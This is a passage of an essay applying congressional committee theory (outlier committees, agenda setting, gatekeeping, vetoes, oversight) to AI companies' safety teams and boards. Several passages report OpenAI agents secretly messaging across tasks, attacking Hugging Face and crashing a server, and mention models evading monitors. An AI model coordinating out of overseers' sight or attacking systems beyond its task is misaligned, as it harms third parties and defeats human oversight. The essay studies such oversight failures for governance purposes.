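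The t-statistic of 17.87 for Armed Services is implausibly high. It implies a standard error of about 1 point. For a committee of 38 people, that means individual scores had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of only 6 points. The same table's figures for environmental subcommittees imply a spread of about 30. With that spread, the t-statistic for Armed Services would be about 3.6, which is still significant, but the one for an eight-member consumer protection subcommittee would fall from 9.57 to about 1.7. Researchers who later tried to replicate the results could not, and they traced the problem to mistakes in how Weingast and Marshall ran their tests.

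Krehbiel (1990), in *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, used similar ratings for the four Congresses from 1979 to 1987 to test whether committees were more extreme and more uniform than the chamber. With few exceptions, he could not confidently reject the possibility that committee and chamber had the same preferences. That is weaker than showing they were the same, particularly for small committees, where chance plays a larger role.

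Hall and Grofman (1990), in *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias*, objected that votes in the full chamber are the wrong data for measuring committee bias. If other members defer to the agriculture committee and vote for its bills, their voting scores will look like the committee's even if they care much less about farming. Hall and Grofman concluded that committee bias is better described as conditional than as rare. One would expect more of it, for example, on a subject that matters a great deal to a few districts and hardly at all to the rest.

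The political scientist James Snyder raised a different problem in 1992. Interest groups tend to rate members on close votes that separate friends from enemies, which pushes moderates' scores towards 0 or 100. This makes the chamber look more divided than it is, so a real difference between a committee and the chamber becomes harder to detect. Later formal work suggests that this bias is usually small, and that under plausible conditions deference does not hide differences in the way Hall and Grofman feared.

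In 1994 Tim Groseclose tried a method that relies on fewer statistical assumptions. *Re-Testing Committee Composition Hypotheses for the U.S. Congress* (Espino and Franz, 2003) describes and repeats it. For the Agriculture Committee, a computer picked 43 House members at random 20,000 times and recorded the median of each set's ratings from a farm group. Groseclose counted the real committee as an outlier if fewer than 5% of the random committees had medians at least as far from the House median as its own.

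He tested 21 combinations of ten committees and relevant ratings, using data from 1985, and found only two outliers. Almost no randomly drawn committees were as extreme as Armed Services on defence, and 2% were as extreme as Appropriations on a business rating. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one outlier in 21 tests. The Agriculture Committee, a textbook example of self-selection, was not close to being an outlier, since 28.5% of the random committees were at least as unusual.

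These results don't support the informational theory either. If a chamber deliberately chose representative committees, they should be closer to its median than randomly chosen ones. Groseclose also tested this, and none of the 21 combinations passed. Most real committees looked much like random selections.

Espino and Franz thought the simulations were "too random", because the minority party would have controlled about 12% of the imaginary committees. When they made each committee's party balance match that of the House, the number of outliers rose from two to four, adding Education and Labor on a trade union rating and Foreign Affairs on the defence rating. In data from 1997, only one of eight combinations was an outlier, the Resources Committee on a conservation group's rating. Espino and Franz concluded that the evidence did not support the main theories of how Congress forms its committees.

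Studies of state legislatures have found similar results. *Outlying committees in the statehouse* (2000) compared committees with their chambers in the lower houses of 12 states. It used surveys and district characteristics as well as votes, which partly meets Hall and Grofman's objection, and outliers were still rare. Outliers were also the exception in the 42 state senates covered by *Legislative organization theory and committee preference outliers in state senates* (2005), and no cultural, political or institutional factor explained where they appeared. In *The existence of preference outlier committees in the 1999-2008 Louisiana House*, Sandahl (2012) found more support for the informational theory than the distributive theory, but the results varied with the measure, the period and the committee.

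A board therefore shouldn't assume that a safety team is an outlier just because its members chose to join. Armed Services shows that self-selection can produce an outlier, and a team that studies catastrophic risks might attract unusually worried people, as a defence committee attracts supporters of defence spending. The board would do better to ask the team's members how strict they think the safeguards should be and compare their answers with its own.

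A subgroup could agree with the board on how strict safeguards should be and still bargain in the way the distributive theory describes. An evaluation team can want more computing power than it needs, just as a legislator with ordinary views can want a grant for the district.

Leaders can also limit self-selection. According to Weingast and Marshall, leaders of the House Appropriations Committee tried to restrain spending in the 1950s and early 1960s by putting members on a subcommittee only if they had no stake in its subject. After they abandoned this rule, spending on public works rose. An AI developer's executives have similar power over appointments, but the rule would be hard to apply to safety work because the people with the strongest views about a risk are often those who have studied it most.

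### Who joins safety teams, and who leaves

Some people join AI developers because they are worried about AI. Joe Carlsmith had led a team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that studied the stakes of developing very powerful AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His move is a bit like a legislator from a farm district asking for a seat on the agriculture committee.

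The same worry can make people leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research (work on the first main stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Shortly before Coxon resigned, Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

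On 8 October, Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, urged safety-minded staff to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned staff about motivated reasoning, having once played down the risks himself so that he could keep doing work he loved. Bengio has an interest in staff leaving, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit AI developer that he says needs more people.

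Bengio quoted Coxon's account of former colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. If the account is accurate, their behavior resembles the deference between subgroups, because everyone looks after their own area and few people challenge the company's direction. The difference is that it comes from fatalism instead of a bargain.

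Bengio concedes that staff have far more information and resources than the public, which is the first argument for staying. Departures could also change what a safety team asks for. Suppose a team of seven recommends the level of strictness that its median member prefers, and the chief executive's preferred level is 4.

| Stage | Members' ideal points | Team's recommendation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
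| Before anyone leaves | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 3 |
| The two strictest members leave | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 2 |
| The chief executive hires two people who share her view | 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 1 |

Departures can also lead to more departures. If people leave whenever the recommendation is at least 2 points less strict than they want, the two members at 9 leave first. The recommendation falls to 6, so the member at 8 leaves too. If nobody replaces them, the recommendation falls further, to 5.5.

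Advice is more informative when the gap is narrower, so the departures might make the team more persuasive and its recommendations less strict. This would be good for the public only if the chief executive's preferred level of protection was already about right. The team would also lose what the leavers knew about its tests, and that loss could easily outweigh the gain in credibility.

The strongest reply on Bengio's side is that the team's recommendation may not matter much. If leadership can choose any strictness it likes, as it can at OpenAI, recommending 5 instead of 7 may have no direct effect on the safeguards. A public resignation might then achieve more than another ignored memo. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's announcement, and that the heads of frontier AI companies increased it further by calling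 for a slowdown. The resignation may have encouraged those calls, but the companies had also just had several alarming incidents. Staff with real influence over decisions have a better reason to stay than staff without it, but many may find it hard to tell whether they have it.

Coxon's resignation also affected a different part of the company than Benton's did. Coxon worked on pretraining, so Anthropic lost a cautious person from the group that builds the models, which may have had fewer cautious people than the safety team.

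Turnover has changed policy in Congress. In the 1970s a Senate subcommittee encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to pursue aggressive consumer protection. Nearly all the subcommittee's members changed after the 1976 election, and in 1979 and 1980 Congress stopped those policies. Weingast and Marshall attribute the reversal to the new members' different preferences, although many observers thought Congress had finally regained control of the agency. Voters had a say in who the new members were, but at an AI developer executives choose the replacements, so a wave of resignations gives them a chance to bring a safety team closer to their own views. An executive who wants a strict team could struggle to build one, because the most cautious candidates will be the hardest to hire if Bengio's appeal succeeds.

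## How can control of the agenda settle the outcome?

A subgroup can influence a decision without persuading anyone if it controls the agenda, meaning what reaches the delegating body, in what order and against what default. An evaluation team might write the only plan the board votes on, or decide that a test result isn't worth the board's time. Agenda control can lead to an outcome the board would never have chosen for itself, even if everyone knows exactly what each safeguard will achieve and what everyone else wants.

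Suppose the board's ideal point is 6 and the default is 2 on the strictness scale from 0 to 10. A board that could consider every option would choose 6. With the same board and default, whoever controls the agenda can make the outcome 10, 2 or 4 instead.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on the default, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The official wants to spend as much as possible. Voters can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because only the official can put a budget to a vote.

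If an evaluation team that wants strictness 10 took the official's place, it could get 10. The default of 2 is 4 points below the board's ideal point and 10 is 4 points above it, so the board is indifferent between them, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that people who are indifferent vote yes. If the default were 5, only 1 point from the board's ideal, the team could get no more than 7. The table shows the outcome for other defaults, and for a product team that wants to launch with safeguards at strictness 2.

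| Default | Outcome if a team that wants 10 writes the proposal | Outcome if a team that wants 2 writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |

The further the default is from what the board wants, the more the proposer can get. A rule that sounds cautious can therefore lead to weak safeguards. Suppose a model stays inside the company unless the board approves a release plan, which is a default of 10. A product team that writes the only plan can get 2, because the board dislikes weak safeguards and no release equally. The rule restrains the product team only if the board can change the plan or ask someone else for another.

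Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition doesn't affect the best size for a worthwhile new one. But in a take-it-or-leave-it vote, it affects what the department can get approved, because voters will accept almost any replacement for a crumbling bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred something cheaper.

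They also warned that a popular reform could backfire. Congress was considering legislation to review federal programmes from a "zero base" at least every five years, to eliminate wasteful ones. But if most members want to keep a programme, the threat of losing it helps the agency that runs it to demand more. An AI developer could make the same mistake by letting safeguards expire by default. If safeguards of 5 carry over to the next model, a strict team can get 7. If they lapse to 2 unless the board renews them, the same team can get 10, and a product team that controls the renewal can let them lapse.

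A fixed launch date can change the default without anyone deciding to change it. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches the High threshold stays unreleased until its safeguards are sufficient. But once a company has promised a model to customers and set aside the computers to run it, staff may start to treat release as what happens unless somebody objects. Not For Private Gain notes that before OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it announced that it planned to do so "soon". OpenAI may have judged the safeguards sufficient by then. If it hadn't, the announcement made a delay more embarrassing and so moved the practical default towards release.

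The model simplifies real decisions, and Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Unlike voters in a school referendum, an executive can ask a rival team for a second plan. Decision-makers may also be unsure what a proposal would achieve or what its author wants. Lupia (1992) studied voters in that position and allowed for two things that might help them, a cost of getting a proposal onto the ballot and endorsements from people they can believe. A chief executive who can't judge a safeguards plan could ask whether the head of security endorses it, but this helps only if the head of security doesn't share the author's reasons for slanting it.

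The original model may also understate the proposer's power, because it allows only one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can make a series of proposals, adapting each one to the default left by the previous vote. Although the voters look ahead and the proposer can't make binding promises about later proposals, the proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default, provided that policies can vary in enough ways.

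Foresight doesn't protect the voters. Suppose three department heads divide 12 blocks of computing power by majority vote, and only the head of product can make proposals. If no proposal passes, security and research get 6 blocks each and product gets none. In a single vote she needs one ally, so she offers security its 6 blocks and takes research's 6 for herself. If she can hold two votes, she can use the first to propose taking all 12. The head of research expects to get nothing in the second vote, because she would choose security as her ally, so he has nothing to gain by refusing, and the proposal passes.

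This can't happen on the strictness scale, because a board that has reached 6 will refuse to move. It also can't happen to a chief executive who decides alone and knows what she wants. The danger is greater for a board whose members disagree about several issues at once, since the proposer can find a different majority for each vote.

### Keeping a question from the board

Gatekeeping is the power to keep a matter from reaching the delegating body. The economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed it in 1983. Suppose the default is 2 and a subgroup's ideal point is 3. The board can't take up the question until the subgroup sends a proposal, but it can then amend that proposal however it likes. If the subgroup proposes 3, the board will amend it to 6, which is 3 points from the subgroup's ideal. The default is only 1 point away, so the subgroup sends nothing and the default stands.

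Both sides would have preferred 3 to 2, but they can't get it because the subgroup can't stop the board from going further once the question is open. Shepsle and Weingast say that a committee that opens the gate and ends up worse off has been "rolled" on the floor, and they conclude that gatekeeping alone is essentially a power to block. In this example, a subgroup would send the board a proposal only if its ideal point were above 4, halfway between the default and what the board would choose.

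It is hard to see why a majority would grant a subgroup gatekeeping power. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005) found in *Gatekeeping* that giving the subgroup an ordinary veto instead can leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. They also surveyed governmental institutions and concluded that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent, even though political scientists routinely assume they exist.

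Committees can still block bills in practice without a written right to do so. Calvo and Sagarzazu (2011), in *Legislator Success in Committee*, examined all the bills proposed in the Argentine House over 25 years. When no party had a majority, a bill's success in committee depended less on the preferences of the largest party's median member and more on those of the committee's median member. A committee's power to block bills therefore seems to depend partly on how firmly someone else controls the committee.

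In an AI company, the gate is more likely to be a set of technical choices than a formal right. Suppose staff must bring the question of safeguards to the board when a model's test score is above a certain threshold, and the board then chooses 6. If the score is lower, the old safeguards of 2 carry over. If staff set the threshold a little higher, some models will keep safeguards of 2 without any discussion. The staff may have good scientific reasons for their choice, but they will also have settled a question of policy.

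The choice of tests can have the same effect. If staff test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon but not whether it can evade its monitors, they will have no evasion results to report. The list of risks that a company tracks can limit the agenda before anyone chooses tests. For example, OpenAI removed harmful manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so its Safety Advisory Group no longer rates that risk under the framework. Because leadership approves changes to the framework, the delegating body can also use the agenda to limit what its advisers consider.

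Staff can also keep a matter from the board by mistake. Not For Private Gain gives a timeline of events before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but it didn't understand why this mattered. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

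OpenAI has not disclosed whether its board's Safety and Security Committee heard about these warnings before the attack. If it didn't, the committee could not use its powers, and testing continued by default. The responders may have honestly thought the activity was minor, but the effect on the committee would have been much the same as if they had hidden it.

A safety board's power to withhold approval is also ineffective if people can release a model without it. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India without approval from the safety board that the two companies ran together. The New York Times reported the test in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. Microsoft could run the model without the board's approval, so withholding approval did not keep the model from users. The case is too old to tell us much about either company's present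 controls, but it shows why a developer should check whether engineers can still switch a model on when the board has made no decision. If they can, the default is release, whatever the formal rules say.

### A veto after the board has amended

Now suppose the subgroup at 3 gets an ex post veto, which lets it reject a proposal after the board has amended it and so restore the default of 2. It will accept anything between 2 and 4, because nothing in that range is further from its ideal point than 2 is. The subgroup can therefore safely send the question to the board. The board knows what the subgroup will accept, so it amends the proposal to 4, which becomes the outcome.

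Only the board benefits from the subgroup's new power. The board gets 4 instead of 2, while the subgroup is as well off as before. This is an example of the advantage that Crombez and colleagues found a veto has over a gate. If the board settled for slightly less than 4, both sides would gain.

Shepsle and Weingast argue that congressional committees owe much of their power to a veto of this kind. The House and the Senate must pass a bill in identical form before it can become law. When they pass different versions of a major bill, negotiators from each chamber usually meet in a conference committee to agree on a single text, which each chamber then accepts or rejects without amending it. The negotiators mostly come from the committees that wrote the bill, so those committees can change it after their chambers have passed it. In the conferences from 1981 to 1983 that Shepsle and Weingast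 examined, about 1% or fewer of the negotiators on ordinary legislation came from outside the relevant committees.

This could explain why members of Congress vote down amendments that they seem to like. Suppose a member prefers an amended bill to the original and prefers either to the status quo. If she expects the committee to block the amended version in conference, she votes against the amendment because passing it would preserve the status quo. She is anticipating the committee's next move, although her vote looks like deference to its expertise. An opponent of the whole bill may propose a popular amendment in the hope that the committee will then block the bill.

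Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast debated this explanation in *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (1987). Krehbiel argued that committees have never had a veto that their chambers could not circumvent, and that the chambers constrain them closely. Shepsle and Weingast defended their model, but the notes to their original paper partly support Krehbiel. If a conference fails, the chambers can resume exchanging amendments or appoint new negotiators. The Speaker also has some discretion over who represents the House, and Shepsle and Weingast identify no rule that forces the Speaker to keep choosing committee members.

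They answer that Congress is usually too busy to start again, so a bill that fails in conference often dies. That seems right for a crowded legislative calendar, but then the veto's strength depends on how long it takes to bypass, and an AI company's executives can often overrule a subgroup in an afternoon.

Shepsle and Weingast's comparison with the British Parliament may therefore suit a company better. The cabinet controls proposals and amendments in both chambers, and ministers owe their positions to the prime minister. Shepsle and Weingast would not expect British committees to have an effective ex post veto. Executives have a similar advantage over a safety group when they choose its members and control what it receives.

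A team that has to carry out a decision may still be able to change it. Suppose an executive approves a filter with strictness 6, but the engineers who must build it prefer 3. Two days before launch, they report that anything stricter than 4 would make the product too slow. Unless the executive is willing to ask for a second opinion or postpone the launch, she will probably settle for 4. The engineers may be right about the speed, but she has little time to check.

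OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more formal veto, since it can halt a release that leadership has approved. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony from Kolter, the committee's chair, who said that besides its two formal requests for a delay, the committee had caused delays "many other times" by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the committee had met no pushback. Leadership that expects these questions has a reason to choose safeguards the committee will accept. The number of formal interventions could therefore understate the committee's influence, although it doesn't show by how much.

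### Which vote comes first

Charles Plott and Michael Levine became interested in agendas partly because they belonged to a flying club that was meeting to vote on the size and composition of its fleet, and both had their own preferences about the planes. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that, in some circumstances, a person appears able to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They presented their research as a first step because nobody yet knew how wide that range of circumstances was.

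The order of questions could change a board's decision on safeguards. Suppose five directors have ideal points of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 9, so the median is still 6. Staff have prepared two plans that rely on filters, with strictness 2 and 6, and two that rely on vetting users, with strictness 4 and 9. The plan at 6 would beat any of the others in a direct vote.

Suppose the chair first asks whether to use filters or vetting, and each director votes for the method that includes her favourite plan. The directors at 4, 9 and 9 choose vetting, which wins three votes to two. The board then chooses between 4 and 9, and 4 wins with the votes of the directors at 2, 4 and 6. If the chair had first asked whether strictness should be at least 6, the directors at 6, 9 and 9 would have voted yes, and 6 would then have beaten 9. Either question is reasonable to ask first, and a chair might pick one without realising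 that the outcome depends on it.

The directors can protect themselves by thinking ahead. If one of the two who want 9 foresees that vetting will lead to 4, she will vote for filters, and the board will end up at 6. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a theoretical literature that found that an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial influence over people who vote sincerely, but much less over people who vote strategically. However, that literature considered only one type of agenda. With the wider variety that real legislatures use, the agenda setter has more influence, even over strategic voters.

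Foresight is enough in the example because one plan beats all the others. If plans differ in several respects, as real safeguards do, there may be no such plan. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. A chair who wants A can hold a vote between B and C and then put the winner against A. If the directors vote sincerely, B wins the first vote and A wins the second. If they think ahead, they will choose C in the first vote because it can beat A. The chair can then put A against C first and keep B for last. Choosing C would now lead to B, and a majority prefers A to B, so the directors choose A. The chair can therefore get A whether the directors vote sincerely or think ahead, as long as she can predict how they will vote.

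Laboratory experiments support the idea that procedures affect outcomes. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, compared committees using simple majority rule with committees using closed rules. In every case, the "core" predicted the committee's choice fairly well. The core is the set of options that no group with the power to replace them would want to replace. Changing the rules can give that power to a different group, which can change the outcome even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

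The chair can also use the agenda to do favours. In an experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) that used payments to set participants' preferences, chairs understood that others tended to return favours and manipulated the agenda to take advantage of this. The manipulation was most profitable when participants could see how each person had voted, because they could then tell who had kept their side of a bargain. A company that shows its staff how each adviser voted may gain some accountability, but it could also help departments trade support.

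### What counts as "safety and security"

Limiting the scope of a body's authority is also a form of agenda control. The approval right of OpenAI's board committee is limited to "safety and security", but OpenAI has never publicly described how it interprets those words. The same words limit the directors' duty to ignore stockholders' interests, so whether a decision is classified as a safety and security matter affects both whether the committee can intervene and which interests the directors may consider.

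Suppose the committee wants strictness 6 for the monitoring of models inside the company, and leadership wants 3. If monitoring counts as safety and security, the committee can insist on 6. If it counts as ordinary engineering, leadership can choose 3, and the committee has no right to object. Whoever decides how monitoring is classified can therefore settle how strict it is without having to win an argument about how much is enough.

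Some decisions are hard to classify. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, for example, could count as a safety matter, a commercial matter or both, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed it. A new training method might make a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If OpenAI treats the method as a research choice, the committee might not learn of it until the model is ready for release. The committee could still delay the release, but OpenAI would already have paid for the training and would be much less willing to start again.

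The agreement with California's Attorney General covers safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, so it would be hard to argue that training is entirely outside the committee's scope. It is less clear whether the committee may approve or reject a particular training method or only review how the company chooses one. The foundation board's written consent, which sets out the committee's authority, might answer this, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

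A very broad definition would give the committee more than its part-time directors could review, because almost everything an AI developer does has some connection to safety. Someone on the staff would have to choose what to show them, and that person would gain much of the control that the definition was supposed to give the committee. A short list of decisions that must always go to the committee, such as starting the largest training runs, would leave less room for this discretion.

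### How an outsider could tell control from agreement

Agreement and agenda control can leave the same public record, in which a subgroup makes a recommendation, the board approves it and nobody objects. Romer and Rosenthal used school budgets in Oregon to suggest a way to distinguish them. A school district there could raise up to a default amount without asking voters. That amount depended on the district's finances in 1916 and grew by 6% a year, so it was much lower in some districts than in others, and zero in many.

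Differences in default budgets should not have affected school spending in Oregon in the 1970s if districts got the budgets their median voters wanted. But if school boards controlled the agenda, districts with low defaults should have spent more than similar districts with higher ones. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing this test when they published their paper, but the reasoning is useful because it doesn't require knowing what happened in private.

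An outsider could look for the same pattern in an AI developer's releases. Suppose two models have similar test results, but one replaces a model with safeguards of 5 and the other replaces a model with safeguards of 2. If the board gets what it wants, both will end up at 6. If a strict team controls a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the first will end up at 7 and the second at 10. A company releases too few comparable models for a proper statistical test, and real safeguards have no numerical score. But it would be suspicious if safeguards changed with the default while the evidence about risk stayed the same.

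Changes in personnel can also suggest who controls the agenda. In the ex post veto example, the subgroup's ideal point is 3 and the outcome is 4. The outcome stays at 4 if new directors move the board's ideal point from 6 to 9, but it rises to 6 if a new head moves the subgroup's ideal point from 3 to 4. Shepsle and Weingast expect the same in Congress, where committee vetoes can limit the effect of even a dramatic change in the chamber's membership, while a change in one committee can be enough to shift policy. An outsider therefore has reason to suspect agenda control if new directors make no difference to safety decisions and a new head of evaluations makes a large one. The evidence is weaker if the executives appointed the new head because they had already decided to change the policy.

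The table lists other signs. None is conclusive, and an outsider will often need documents or testimony from inside the company to check them.

| What to check | Suggests agreement | Suggests agenda control |
|---|---|---|
| Options the board received | Several plans, each with test results | One plan and the default |
| Timing | The board considered the safeguards before the company set a launch date | The board first saw the plan just before launch |
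| Thresholds | Staff set them before testing | Staff moved them after seeing the results |
| The board's earlier position | It matches what the board approved | It differs, and no new evidence explains the change |
| Matters that reached the board by another route | The board supports what the subgroup did | The board reverses what the subgroup did |

The last sign is probably the most informative, because it shows what the board does when the subgroup no longer controls whether the board hears about a matter. But it can be hard to interpret. In June, OpenAI's responders advised that it didn't need to stop the evaluation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced stricter safeguards and slowed some of its training. Senior leaders might have ordered a stop in June if someone had asked them, or they might have agreed with the responders then and changed their minds only because of the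 attack. To tell which, an outsider would need to know who received the June warning and what they decided.

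## When can the delegating body still check a subgroup's judgement?

A board that can overrule its evaluation team still has to know when to do so. Suppose the team makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. If the board overrules 10 at random, it will on average correct one mistake and reverse nine sound recommendations, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to 18.

Even a fairly good check may not help. Suppose the team makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the board's advisers object to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. If the board overrules the team whenever they object, it corrects 8 mistakes and makes 9 new ones, which leaves 11 wrong decisions, one more than if it had approved everything. If the advisers object to only 5% of the sound recommendations, the average falls to 6.5 wrong decisions.

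These figures give all mistakes equal weight. If following a wrong recommendation would release a dangerous model, while overruling a sound one would only cause a delay, the board should accept more false objections. But it still needs some way to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole set out the theory of formal and real authority in their 1997 paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a manager and a subordinate face several possible projects. Either can try to find out what the projects are worth, but may fail. Some projects are so bad that an uninformed manager would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

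If the manager learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns this, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because it is probably better for her than doing nothing. She has the formal right to decide in both cases, but he has real authority when only he knows what the projects are worth.

The manager can regain control by learning more herself, but the subordinate then has less reason to investigate because she will often ignore his choice. For example, suppose the best plan is worth 1 to a board, the evaluation team's favourite is worth 0.8 on average, and having no plan is worth 0. Suppose also that the team finds a plan less often as the board learns to answer more questions itself.

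| Questions the board masters itself | Questions on which the team finds a plan | Board's average result, before the cost of its own work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.71 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.83 |

The board has to master more than 75% of the questions to do better than one that leaves everything to the team. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because many safety researchers would investigate a danger even if they expected the board to ignore them. But a board that often reopens its specialists' work could discourage them without learning enough to replace them.

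Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Two of them, an overloaded manager and an urgent decision, are common at an AI developer just before a launch. Overload can have a benefit, since a manager with too many subordinates can't interfere much with any of them, so they may take more initiative.

### When a report deserves belief

A board can learn from a team's report without mastering the question itself. *Learning from Oversight* (1994), by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, studies how legislators can learn from people who know more than they do. Legislators have reason to believe a report if its author shares their interests, if they might verify it, if the author would face a penalty for a false report, or if the report took substantial effort or money to produce. The last three conditions can make a report credible even when the author's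 preferences differ widely from the legislators'.

Verification and penalties work together. Let g be what a team gains from a misleading report, q the probability that the board detects it, and L the penalty if it does. Honesty pays if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

qL ≥ g

If g is 1 and L is 5, q must be at least 0.2. If the board also reverses the decision when it detects a misleading report, the team loses its gain as well, so q only needs to be at least 1/6.

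A board that lacks time or staff may not reach even these modest levels. Suppose it receives 40 safety reports a year, needs three days to check one properly, and has 24 days a year for this work. It can then check 8 reports, or 20%. That is just enough if checking a misleading report always exposes it. If checking exposes it only half the time, q falls to 0.1 and the penalty would have to double to 10. If the company then produces 80 reports a year, q falls to 0.05 and the penalty would have to be 20.

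Companies can't keep raising the penalty, because few can do much worse to an employee than dismiss them. A check may also fail to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. If a company punishes every report that turns out to be wrong, its staff may start calling difficult results "inconclusive".

The committee can make fewer checks if it concentrates them on the reports where the team has more to gain from misreporting. Suppose 36 of the 40 reports are routine, with a gain from misreporting of 0.5, and four clear a major model for launch, with a gain of 3. At a penalty of 5, the committee needs to check 10% of the routine reports and 60% of the launch reports. That is an average of six checks a year, compared with 24 if it checked every report at the higher rate. The team must not be able to predict which reports the committee will check.

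A report can be credible without any check if the sender must give up something valuable to make it. Suppose an evaluation team can demand a week's delay only by giving up computing power that it values at 2. If the team values preventing a serious danger at 3 and delaying a launch over a minor one at 1, it will demand the delay only when the danger is serious. If it values the computing power at 4, it will stay silent in both cases. People may also believe an employee who resigns in protest, because the employee gave up a good job, but each employee can do this only once.

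Penalties and costs only deter people who know the truth and are tempted to hide it. A team that has honestly misread a test expects no penalty, so a larger penalty won't make it more accurate. To correct the error, the board needs somebody who can find it.

### Routine inspection and complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways to find such problems. In what they called "police patrol" oversight, Congress routinely examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, using hearings, studies and field visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine an agency's decisions and object to them, then responds when they do.

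Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it inspected so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that its members sensibly preferred to rely on complaints. Inspectors spend much of their time on work that turns out to be fine, and they can miss violations outside their sample. Complaints direct members to violations that bother somebody, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding them. Members can also win voters' gratitude by fixing the problem.

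This argument works best when people outside the agency can see what it has done. A farmer knows when a subsidy payment doesn't arrive, but a model under test has no customers to notice a problem. If only the evaluation team can interpret the test logs, any complaint about its report will have to come from one of its own members.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody outside the team notices a misleading report. Even if that person always complains and the board always investigates, q is only 0.1, half the value needed for honest reporting in the example above. Protecting whistleblowers makes people more willing to speak, but it doesn't help them notice problems that only the team can recognise. Lupia and McCubbins add that people who complain may have their own reasons to exaggerate, so the board also has to judge whether to believe them.

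Complaints may also come too late. An AI developer can't retrieve stolen weights the way an agency can make a late subsidy payment. Inspection is more likely to find a problem before it does harm.

Developers can automate some of this inspection, but doing so takes a lot of computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. A board would still need someone to tell it what the monitors had found, and that person could be wrong or have reasons to play down the findings.

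### The record of OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal authority to halt a release. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, about how the committee had used that authority. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he mentioned the two formal requests for a delay and other delays caused by the committee's requests for information.

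We can learn little from the count of two, because a committee that missed most problems would also make few formal requests. The requests for information are better evidence, because they suggest that members studied the material and found gaps in it. But there is no public account of which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the members.

The committee's resources are less impressive. Its members are part-time, and the OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Not For Private Gain found that the known hires worked on grants and general operations. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have been describing the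 foundation's whole role. Still, the committee appears to have no inspectors of its own, and his answer is consistent with that.

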